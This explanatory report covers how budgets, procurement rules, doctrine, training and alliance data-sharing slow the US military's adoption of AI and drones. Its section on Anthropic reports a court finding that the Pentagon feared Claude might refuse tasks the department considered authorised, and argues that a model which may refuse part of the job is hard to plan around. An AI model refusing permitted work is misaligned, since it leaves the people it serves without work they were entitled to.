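The money arrives 22 months after the command identifies the need, and AI could change a great deal in that time. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 5.5 times in 22 months, an increase of about 45 times (2^5.5). If the best model could do a one-hour task when the command identified its need, the best model in October 2028 could do a 45-hour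 task.

The military value of AI would not necessarily grow 45-fold, because the test tasks are mostly software problems with clear scoring and no enemy, and an AI that can work alone for a week does not speed up missile deliveries. The trend may also slow.

How much the delay matters depends on what the contract specifies. A contract for access to a supplier's current models could provide the 2028 model in 2028, while one that fixed the design in 2026 would provide an outdated one. GAO warned in 2025 that the Pentagon's traditional process of setting requirements years in advance risks delivering systems that are already obsolete, according to AviationPros' *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones*.

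When Congress misses the October deadline, as it often does, it usually passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution. This lets departments spend at roughly the previous year's rate but generally bars them from starting new programmes or increasing production. For fiscal year 2027, Congress sent President Trump a stopgap lasting until 11 December 2026, according to a sidebar to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*. A similar stopgap in 2028 would lengthen the wait in the example to about 24 months, enough for six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. If Congress does not pass even a stopgap, much of the government shuts down. Steckler notes that the 2025 shutdown, the longest in American history, delayed money for various defence contracts.

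### Why prototypes get stuck

Congress also divides the money by purpose. Research and development money pays for design and testing, and the Pentagon has two years to commit it. Procurement money buys finished equipment and is usually available for three years. Operations and maintenance money covers running costs such as fuel, repairs and many software subscriptions, and is available for one year. Officials can move only limited sums between these categories without asking Congress.

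The categories suit a tank, which engineers design, factories build and mechanics repair in successive stages, but they suit AI software less well because developers keep changing it while soldiers use it. Since fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon has tried a single category for some software projects.

A team with research money can often hire a company to build a prototype within months, under agreements that skip many of the usual contracting rules. But to buy a thousand copies, the team needs procurement money, which someone normally has to request about two years ahead, before anyone knows whether the prototype works. A small company may run out of cash while it waits.

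*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Pentagon whose impressive AI pilots never spread. Plumb and Horowitz criticised the decision to move the Pentagon's chief AI office into the research department because they thought the department would treat working tools as experiments. As a counterexample to the stalled pilots, they cite a project to connect the military's command centres. It had a basic working version after 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Plumb used to run the AI office, which led the project, so she has reason to praise it. Still, the project shows that software can get past the prototype stage when its users, its engineers and senior officials work on it together.

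Some funding routes can shorten the wait. The Pentagon can ask congressional committees to let it transfer money from another programme, and it has special procedures for urgent needs in combat. A fund set up in 2022, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), provides procurement money for products that are nearly ready. Congress can also pass a one-off spending law. None of these guarantees a place in the following year's budget.

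Giving the Pentagon more freedom would leave Congress with less control over how officials spend public money. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a House subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of his funding request when he wanted room to experiment. Congress also keeps old equipment in the budget. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on one that can cope better with jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly refused because they were dissatisfied with the Air Force's plans to replace it.

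### Replicator and LUCAS

The Biden administration's Replicator initiative tried to get around the budget cycle. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, promised that within 18 to 24 months the military would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose. A normal new programme would probably have had to wait for fiscal year 2026, which began two months after Replicator's deadline. Hicks instead used money the services already had.

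By August 2025 the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds of drones. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Steckler reports that most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

Some officials still regarded Replicator as a success. According to DefenseScoop (2025), T.S. Allen, who ran its first phase until the summer of 2025, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and there were "thousands more on contract". Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that Allen believed the goal was on track when he left. Supporters also credit Replicator with changing how the Pentagon buys new technology. But Hicks had promised deliveries, and soldiers cannot use a drone that is only on contract. If the companies eventually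 supplied the rest, Replicator is an example of a delay rather than a permanent limit.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause of the shortfall. Hicks had presented the lack of a separate budget as a way to avoid new bureaucracy, but it left Replicator dependent on the services' existing bureaucracy. Because the money came from the services, they required the team to use their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft, and some of them may have lacked the necessary technical knowledge. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

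Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official at the time, agrees that bureaucracy got in the way and adds that the funding was too small. Asia Times, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the initial funding at $1 billion and mentions rising costs and software problems. At $100,000 each, 2,000 Switchblades would have cost $200 million, a fifth of that. Their price alone therefore does not explain the shortfall, although the money also had to pay for land and sea systems. Steckler also partly blames weak American manufacturing. Faster deliveries would not have solved everything, because the units receiving the drones lacked doctrine for using them.

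LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, reached combat less than a year after its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, won a contract worth only $30 million. The company may have had as few as 15 employees. The Pentagon's APFIT program supplied the money, so SpektreWorks did not have to wait for a new budget line. It also helped that Iran had already shown that the design worked, and that the war with Iran gave American forces an immediate use for it.

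The comparison is too favorable to LUCAS, because a drone can reach combat in small numbers, whereas Replicator's goal was thousands. Steckler says it is unclear how many LUCAS drones SpektreWorks can build. The Pentagon said in November that it had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command during 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). That total may include LUCAS and other models, but it suggests that the Pentagon can now deliver more drones in a year than Replicator did in two.

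### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which officials from across the services reviewed major requirements before programmes could go ahead. It also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each of whom controls a group of related systems. Under this arrangement, one executive could have managed both halves of the Switchblade. Congress included parts of the SPEED Act and the FoRGED Act, two bills meant to speed up buying, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

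These reforms let a service settle a requirement sooner and an executive sign a contract sooner, but they do less to speed up the budgeting in between. The fiscal year still begins in October, and Congress still has to appropriate the money. The command with a need in December 2026 would still normally wait until October 2028 unless it could use a flexible fund.

Steckler supports faster buying but sees several drawbacks. JCIDS was slow, but it helped establish what the military needed. Without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build, and the services may buy systems that cannot work together. The new executives must also handle contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity, work that several teams used to share. They have fewer people to help them because the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Pressure for speed could lead them to skip checks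 of technical data, and the Pentagon has also cut its testing office.

Putting one office in charge does not guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, yet its delays add up to more than a decade and its costs have grown by $250 billion. A 2011 Army history of defence acquisition reform, subtitled "an elusive goal", found that many earlier studies of defence buying had reached similar conclusions and led to only minor improvements.

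### Drone Dominance

The Drone Dominance Program, which Hegseth launched in July 2025, is the best public test of the new approach. Military operators fly companies' drones in trials called gauntlets, and companies that score higher receive larger orders. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the Pentagon originally planned to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each. The money came from the "Big Beautiful Bill", a one-off law outside the annual appropriations. The Pentagon chose its first suppliers in March 2026, about eight months after the launch, compared with a 22-month wait for money in the normal cycle.

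Deliveries have been slower. The companies were supposed to deliver half of their first orders within 2.5 months and the rest within 4.5 months. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that more than five months after the competition, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 percent. Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. AviationPros gives the size of the first order as 30,000, which would put the companies further behind.

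Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American law, which restricts the use of Chinese components in military drones. He says officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to make the missing parts. The programme has therefore shifted the bottleneck from contracts to factories. Relaxing the law could ease the shortage quickly, but American forces would then depend on Chinese parts for weapons they might need in a war against China.

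The drones seem to be improving. In the second gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado in the summer of 2026, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km. In the first gauntlet, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 km. Part of the gain may come from the new format, which tested long-range models separately from those meant for close combat.

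The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Neros, one of the three companies that finished their first orders, will supply 14,000 of them, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Officials say the new drones are cheaper, but Defense Daily reports that the programme had valued this round at $300 million. That would be $5,000 per drone, the same average price as in the first round.

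The goal has also shrunk. The acting head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that runs the programme, told AviationPros that he aimed to buy about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027. The budget is now about $1.1 billion, so the average cost has risen from about $2,900 per drone in the original plan to $4,400. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and at that rate 250,000 would last about four weeks. But the United States might not fight in the same way, and the programme is also meant to create factories that could expand production in a war.

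The latest round, for reusable bomber drones, depended heavily on foreign companies. The Pentagon postponed it from October to November because Ukrainian competitors were struggling with export controls, shipping and visas, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies* (2026). Six of the eight companies that competed on 13 November were Ukrainian. Swarm Defense, an American competitor, built its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026). A company can evidently design a new drone much faster than the American government can get the money to buy it in quantity through the normal budget cycle.

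Fighting for survival has changed how Ukraine buys military equipment. Its defence ministry buys drones through a central agency, and frontline units can also choose some equipment themselves. The ministry says its agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 up to October as in the same period of 2025, but even in wartime deliveries grew more slowly than orders, rising almost 3.7-fold (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). Ukraine also has cheap Chinese parts, low wages and money from its allies, advantages the Pentagon could not get by copying its procedures. Ukraine still cannot spend all the money on offer, and had not yet used €15.4 billion of the European Union defence support available for 2026.

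### Anthropic and the terms of use

A contract for an AI model may also restrict how the buyer uses it. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In early 2026 Anthropic demanded assurances that the government would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

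On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The war with Iran began on 28 February, when American forces were reportedly using Claude within Maven to prepare strikes.

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, said a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views. It also says a ruling against it would expose other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

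The government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. She wrote that the government's record justifying its actions "is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

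On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why it does it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its ability, in theory, to send updates.

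On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

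Both sides' positions could slow integration. A commander cannot safely build a procedure around a model that may refuse part of the job. A company may hesitate to adapt its products for the military if it could lose other customers in a disagreement over terms. Removing a model also forces units to test a replacement and learn how it behaves. The Pentagon can reduce its dependence on any one company by keeping several suppliers' models ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted, though Steckler notes that both then faced criticism and resignations.

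Nobody has published an estimate of how much removing Claude will slow Maven. If the official's target-processing figures are right, Maven without a language model could still process about three times as many targets a day as American forces struck on average in the Iran campaign, so removing Claude might mean more work for staff without reducing the number of strikes.

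## Doctrine, training and organisation

A unit that receives a new system has to learn how to fight with it. The Pentagon's checklist for changing how it fights has eight headings: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel (military equipment), leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Buying an AI system covers only materiel. Changing the others can take years, even in wartime. Steckler notes that the Army and Marine Corps did not start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine until several years into the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

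### Airspace, frequencies and repairs

Suppose a battalion receives 100 drones with excellent AI. Someone has to keep them from hitting one another, passing helicopters and the battalion's own artillery shells. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 make 4,950. Human controllers usually avoid checking every pair by giving each user a separate block of airspace for a set time, but 100 blocks would soon fill the low airspace above a battalion. Software could pack the drones closer together if it had the position of every aircraft and the path of every shell, but all nearby units would have to share that data. Signals officers have a similar problem with radio frequencies, because drones and friendly jammers need the same ones.

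Repairs also need planning. A representative of an American defence company told Steckler that the catapults that launch larger drones in Ukraine reliably break after about 20 launches. At ten launches a day, a catapult would last two days. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy asked what happens when a seagull flies into the air intake of a crewless ship, with nobody on board to clear it. Each extra model of drone also needs its own batteries and spare parts, so a force that lets every unit choose its own drones may adapt faster but will be harder to supply.

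### Redesigning a headquarters staff

A force can add AI to an existing procedure, such as the way a headquarters plans operations, or redesign the procedure around it. Most Western headquarters staffs have separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and so on, an arrangement that dates to Napoleon's time. To plan an operation, the sections study the mission, prepare options, brief the commander and write orders. They spend much of that time waiting for meetings and for one another's work.

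In a hypothetical example, a plan takes 24 hours, of which the staff spend 8 on analysis, 6 on writing and 10 waiting. An AI that did all the writing instantly would cut the total to 18 hours. If it also cut the analysis to 1 hour, the plan would take 11 hours, almost all of it waiting. To reduce the time much further, staff sections would have to work on a single shared plan instead of passing documents to one another. If that cut the waiting to 2 hours, the plan would take 3 hours.

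Jensen and Strohmeyer propose such a redesign in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by CSIS in July 2025. They argue that the Napoleonic staff is too slow for war with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They examine three designs for a smaller staff and prefer one they call Adaptive, in which people and agents keep revising the plan together. They also expect China to attack American command networks, which makes a large, centralised headquarters vulnerable. An article in Military Strategy Magazine likewise describes spreading out command posts as a way to survive.

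The proposal is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. No army is known to have run a wartime headquarters this way. The Pentagon's AI office supported the research, and Strohmeyer works for the supplier Scale AI. Jensen and Strohmeyer want people to take over if the networks fail, but a staff of 20 cannot do by hand the work that once took 2,000 people. A small staff therefore needs backup computers or a much simpler way of planning for when the networks fail.

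Officers would need different training too. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen wrote that they should learn how agents work and how to build them, and that the military should test the new staffs under cyber and electronic attack. Without such changes, he expected the military to keep "adding more people to solve ever more complex problems". CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* proposes adding technical staff to the Army's schools and using their exercises to train AI as well as officers. This would take years to have an effect, because officers attend these schools only every few years.

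### Counting users and measuring performance

The Pentagon has been much faster to give people general AI tools. GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial models, is one of the seven flagship projects in Hegseth's January memorandum, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The department's number of AI users is growing fast, but this is weak evidence that work has improved, because someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The time saved on the 101st Airborne Division's cyber workflow is better evidence, though the developers did not say whether the faster work contained more errors.

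A fair test of a planning tool would give several staffs the same exercise, let a randomly chosen half use the tool, and have judges score the plans without knowing which staffs had used it. The US Army could run such a test with Next Generation Command and Control, new software it has been trying out with the 4th Infantry Division since 2025. The current trial can show that the software runs and that soldiers can use it, but showing that the division fights better would require comparing it with a similar unit that kept the old system.

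### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

The Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones is an example of a force adding a new machine without redesigning much around it. Steckler (2026), who joined one of the squadrons in 2016, describes the attempt partly from experience in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade*.

The idea began with an experiment in Iraq in 2006, when the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade paired Apache helicopters with the drones of Task Force ODIN to find roadside bombs and important enemy fighters. Some of the drones were armed, and the soldiers kept modifying them, for example to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, told Steckler that the pairing raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. He defined success as killing the enemy with no American casualties.

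On those figures, failures fell from 20 in every 100 missions to as few as 5. But this is a commander's account of his own brigade, and "as much as" suggests the best result rather than the average. The paired missions may also have had better intelligence or easier targets, since nobody assigned the drones at random.

The programme that began in 2014 had the narrower purpose of replacing the Army's retiring Kiowa Warrior scout helicopters, which found targets for the Apaches. The Army chose the Shadow, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, because it was familiar, available and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle. For the first time, the Army put drones and helicopters under the same battalion-level commander. An Apache crew could watch the Shadow's video in the cockpit and take control of the drone.

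The Shadow drone was a poor partner for the Apache. It took too long to launch and could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. The squadrons trained to fly undetected from rough sites, but the Shadow was noisy and needed a solid runway. Badly placed antennas disrupted its link to the cockpit, and Apache pilots were too busy to fix the problem in flight. Apache and Shadow crews also trained far apart, in Arizona and Alabama. Units investigated Shadow crashes almost as thoroughly as helicopter crashes, which discouraged crews from experimenting with a cheap, uncrewed aircraft.

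Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander told Steckler that his unit already had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft there.

This bad news did not travel up the chain of command. When mid-ranking officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed poor leadership or a lack of effort. Lower-level commanders knew that the Army promoted people who reported success. Steckler's squadron became the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in a training environment arranged around the Shadow's limits. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in late 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. It ended the programme in 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

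A few reluctant commanders are enough to stop most complaints. If complaints have to pass through four levels of command, and the commander at each level passes on half of them, only one in 16 reaches the top. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for reporting equipment that does not work, which would bypass those levels.

### Whether culture was to blame

Steckler calls the failure to change the organisation "fundamentally a people problem", and he has evidence that Army Aviation undervalued drones. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran its training centre, dismissed calls to invest in more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

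But the crews who left their Shadows behind were resisting that aircraft, not drones in general. According to Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, infantry units had considered the Shadow a "valued asset" for reconnaissance, whereas aviation units saw it as "just a liability". The Apache pilots of 2006 had also been enthusiastic about working with drones. A more suitable drone might therefore have succeeded in the same squadrons. Culture better explains why the Army kept the Shadow for so long than why the crews disliked it.

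Steckler observes that the military resists new methods but sticks to a change once it has begun. If military culture explains both, it is hard to say what behaviour it would rule out. Promotion incentives explain both more precisely, because officers can damage their careers by trying something that might fail and also by admitting that it has failed. Leaders can also change promotion rules sooner than they can change attitudes.

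Resistance has sometimes delayed useful tools. Senior Ukrainian leaders at first rejected first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. This gave Russia an early advantage, until demand from the front overcame the leaders' doubts. But the special operators in Somalia were right to disconnect the first version of Maven, and the squadrons that left their Shadows behind were probably right too.

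In these few cases, the people who used the equipment judged it more accurately than their superiors did. Users will not always be right, since some tools become useful only after months of practice, and people who know little about AI may distrust it without good reason. A unit's refusal to use a system is therefore useful evidence about the system if the unit has been properly trained on it and can explain what went wrong.

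### Training and careers

The United States is setting up schools for small drones, but their courses are short by Ukrainian standards. Steckler gives these figures:

| Training | Time |
|---|---|
| Marine Corps small-drone courses | 2 to 15 days |
| Army Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course | 3 weeks |
| Ukrainian first-person-view pilot, until minimally effective in battle | about 3 months |
| US Army operator of a larger drone, until safe to fly real missions | at least a year |

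The comparison is rough because the Ukrainian figure is the soldiers' own estimate of when a pilot becomes useful, while American graduates can keep practising in their units. The two countries differ more in how many pilots they train. The US Army runs its three-week course six times a year, and one class in August 2025 had 28 soldiers. If every class were that size, the course would train 168 people a year. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

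AI could reduce the need for some of this training. Terminal guidance helps average pilots more than highly skilled ones, so it partly replaces skill. This is a modest counterexample to premise 4. But a pilot must still get the drone close to the target, and engineers must keep updating its software.

Forces need training on new equipment even when they need the equipment urgently. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and experienced pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived 15 months after the agreement. Ukraine then needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and suffered crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

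A force also has to keep the people it trains. Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial jobs that go with their rank. The warrant officers who led Shadow platoons did not need experience operating drones. The Army has created new careers in AI and robotics, but few of these specialists will work alongside the soldiers who fly small drones, because AI officers need graduate-level education and the Army will not assign robotics technicians below brigade level.

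Helicopter crews could fill some of the gap. The Army is cutting 6,500 aviation posts over two years, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack* reports that the Army is halving the number of Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade. Steckler suggests paying departing aviators to move to drone units, since they already know how to manage airspace and make quick tactical decisions.

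### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants a new organisation to take on many of these problems. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide drones and robots for all the services (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In April, DefenseScoop (2026) had reported that he intended to create a smaller command under an existing one. The same month, Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command (U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

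The new US Autonomous Warfare Command will have its own people, budget and buying powers, and "dedicated military career pathways" for officers and enlisted soldiers, according to the founding memorandum quoted in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026). Such careers could solve drone operators' problems of low status and few prospects. The target date is 1 October 2027.

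National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create Hegseth's new autonomous command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that Congress may not pass.

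Analysts also disagree about how separate drone forces should be. The Army War College's journal, War Room (2026), warns against developing drones as an independent arm, but also against treating them as tools that help existing arms do what they already do. It argues that the Army made both mistakes with aircraft and tanks between the world wars. Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army* uses the history of tanks to argue for a separate drone branch that would still fight alongside the other arms.

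The Apache–Shadow programme treated drones as mere helpers. A separate command could make the opposite mistake and develop drones that suit its own specialists better than the infantry. The current plan partly guards against this. The command would support the existing regional commands, and the Army issued guidance on 1 October to create autonomous units within its aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineer forces.

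The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, have promised to buy more of what works and cut the rest. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide. They did not say when operational testing would begin. A rule like this might have ended the Shadow programme years earlier, but only if someone other than the programme's supporters had designed the exercises, because Steckler's squadron passed its gunnery test under conditions chosen to suit the drone. The Army will soon have another chance to set fair tests, since its October guidance calls for new teams of crewed and uncrewed systems by fiscal year 2028.

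## Sharing data and systems among allies

The United States expects to fight most large wars alongside allies, so its units may have to share AI systems and data with foreign units that have different software, laws and orders. This sharing depends on three conditions, any of which can fail independently: the systems must be able to exchange data, the governments must permit the exchange, and the receiving unit must be willing and authorised to act on the data.

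### From a Polish drone to a German gun

Suppose a Polish drone near the Lithuanian border films a Russian rocket launcher, and the only gun within range belongs to the German brigade in Lithuania. Software on the drone writes a short report giving the launcher's type, its position and the time.

The German computer may be unable to read the report because the two armies use separate networks and different formats. Someone then has to retype it, which takes time and introduces errors. In the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, for example, the networks of more than three dozen countries could not communicate at first, which made it harder to coordinate artillery strikes. NATO then built a shared system, the Afghan Mission Network, and drafted agreements on sharing intelligence (Lin-Greenberg 2020, *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*).

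Even if the computers connect perfectly, Poland may be unwilling to release the report. The video could reveal how well the drone's camera works at night, or a third country may have supplied the tip that sent the drone there. Governments therefore often share only finished intelligence, such as a written assessment without the technical details. That is enough to aim a gun but not to train an AI, which needs large quantities of raw images and signals. Governments also worry about how the recipient will use what they share. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that Washington often causes such problems, partly because of dysfunction in its bureaucracy.

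Finally, the German commander may have the report and still not fire. German rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force, might require a second source, or the commander might not trust a Polish algorithm. Allies can also have larger disagreements that better data links would not settle. In November 2026 NATO did not support a Polish proposal to shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine, although three Russian missiles fell on Polish territory that month, according to UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense*.

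Suppose a Polish drone spots a launcher and its report must reach the German army. If sending the report takes five seconds, clearing it for release takes 20 minutes and the German checks take ten minutes, a launcher that leaves after half an hour escapes. A faster network would save at most five seconds. The two armies would gain far more by agreeing in advance that Polish drones may send a target's type and position automatically, without the video.

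### Why common standards take so long

If every pair of countries builds its own two-way translator, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translators. NATO has 32 members, so it would need 496. With a common standard, each country needs only one translator between its own format and the shared one, or 32 in all. A 33rd member would add 32 translators without the standard and one with it.

Real militaries have many systems each. If each of the 32 militaries had ten, there would be 49,600 possible links between systems in different countries, compared with 320 translators under a common standard. Most of those pairs, such as a payroll system and a foreign radar, never need to exchange data, but the advantage of a standard is still very large.

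NATO already has standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, for thousands of systems and processes, from refuelling equipment to satellite imagery. New ones take a long time to agree because each country would prefer the others to adopt its format and pay for the conversion. Companies that profit from a closed format have little reason to help. After the members agree, each has to change equipment that may stay in service for decades. A standard can also specify where the word "confirmed" goes in a message without defining it, so one army may use it for a sighting by two sensors and another for a single analyst's opinion.

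Standards can also help with permission. STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778 cover security labels that a computer can read and attach to a file. Software can then check instantly whether a German user may open a Polish image. An official still has to choose the label, and a cautious official will choose a restrictive one.

The Pentagon has tried to make networks like the one in Afghanistan permanent, under the name Mission Partner Environment. These networks support a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect sensors and weapons across the American services and with allies. GAO reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its investments in that plan or measure its progress. Without one, it is hard to tell how much easier sharing has become.

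Some kinds of data are much easier to share than others. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026) reports that NATO and its members already use a common tool for air-to-air refuelling, while MEDUSA, a tool for combining sensor data, was still in development in March. This is probably because a refuelling schedule reveals less than a sensor's raw output.

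### How AI could strain an alliance

Lin-Greenberg argued in 2020 that AI would make it harder for allies to operate and make decisions together. His first concern was a division between members with military AI and members without it. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO countries had few precision-guided weapons or little training with them, so a few allies did most of the work. The same could happen with AI, and the better-equipped members could come to resent the rest.

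Shared data also gives an enemy more places to attack. If each of an alliance's 32 members independently had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an intruder corrupt its data, the chance of at least one corruption would be 1 − 0.99^32, or about 28 percent. An enemy would improve its odds further by targeting the member with the weakest defences. Faked orders might also work better in a coalition, because soldiers are less familiar with a foreign chain of command. In 2019 criminals used a clone of an executive's voice to persuade an employee of a British energy firm to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

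One of his proposed remedies is secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several countries compute a joint result without showing one another their data. An alliance could use it to identify objects in satellite images while each member kept its images secret. But the secrecy would also make corrupted data harder for the other members to notice.

His argument about decisions is mainly that faster warfare leaves allies less time to negotiate before they use force. NATO faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. After the Soviet bloc modernised its forces, those figures fell to 14 days and four days. NATO responded by improving its communications, holding more exercises, and letting senior commanders order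 some defensive measures without waiting for politicians.

Lin-Greenberg suggests giving commanders similar authority in advance for fast, AI-enabled attacks, though he warns that junior officers might use force in ways their governments do not want. This should work well for missile defence, where the members can agree beforehand to stop a missile heading for one of their cities. It will help less in cases like the Polish proposal, where the members disagree about the action itself.

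Allies may also trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey he cites, 25 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 13 percent of Japanese, 21 percent of Canadians and 40 percent of Poles. The respondents were members of the public, not officers, and the survey is eight years old. A commander who doubts an ally's AI could ask to see the original image, but the ally would then have to decide whether to release it.

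His worry about members without AI now looks less serious for software than it did in 2020, because a country that cannot develop a system can buy one or use one the alliance has bought.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the command that plans and runs its military operations. NATO signed the contract six months after setting out its requirements and planned to start using the software within 30 days, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*. That is quick for an alliance of 32 governments, and it helped that the United States had already used the product for years.

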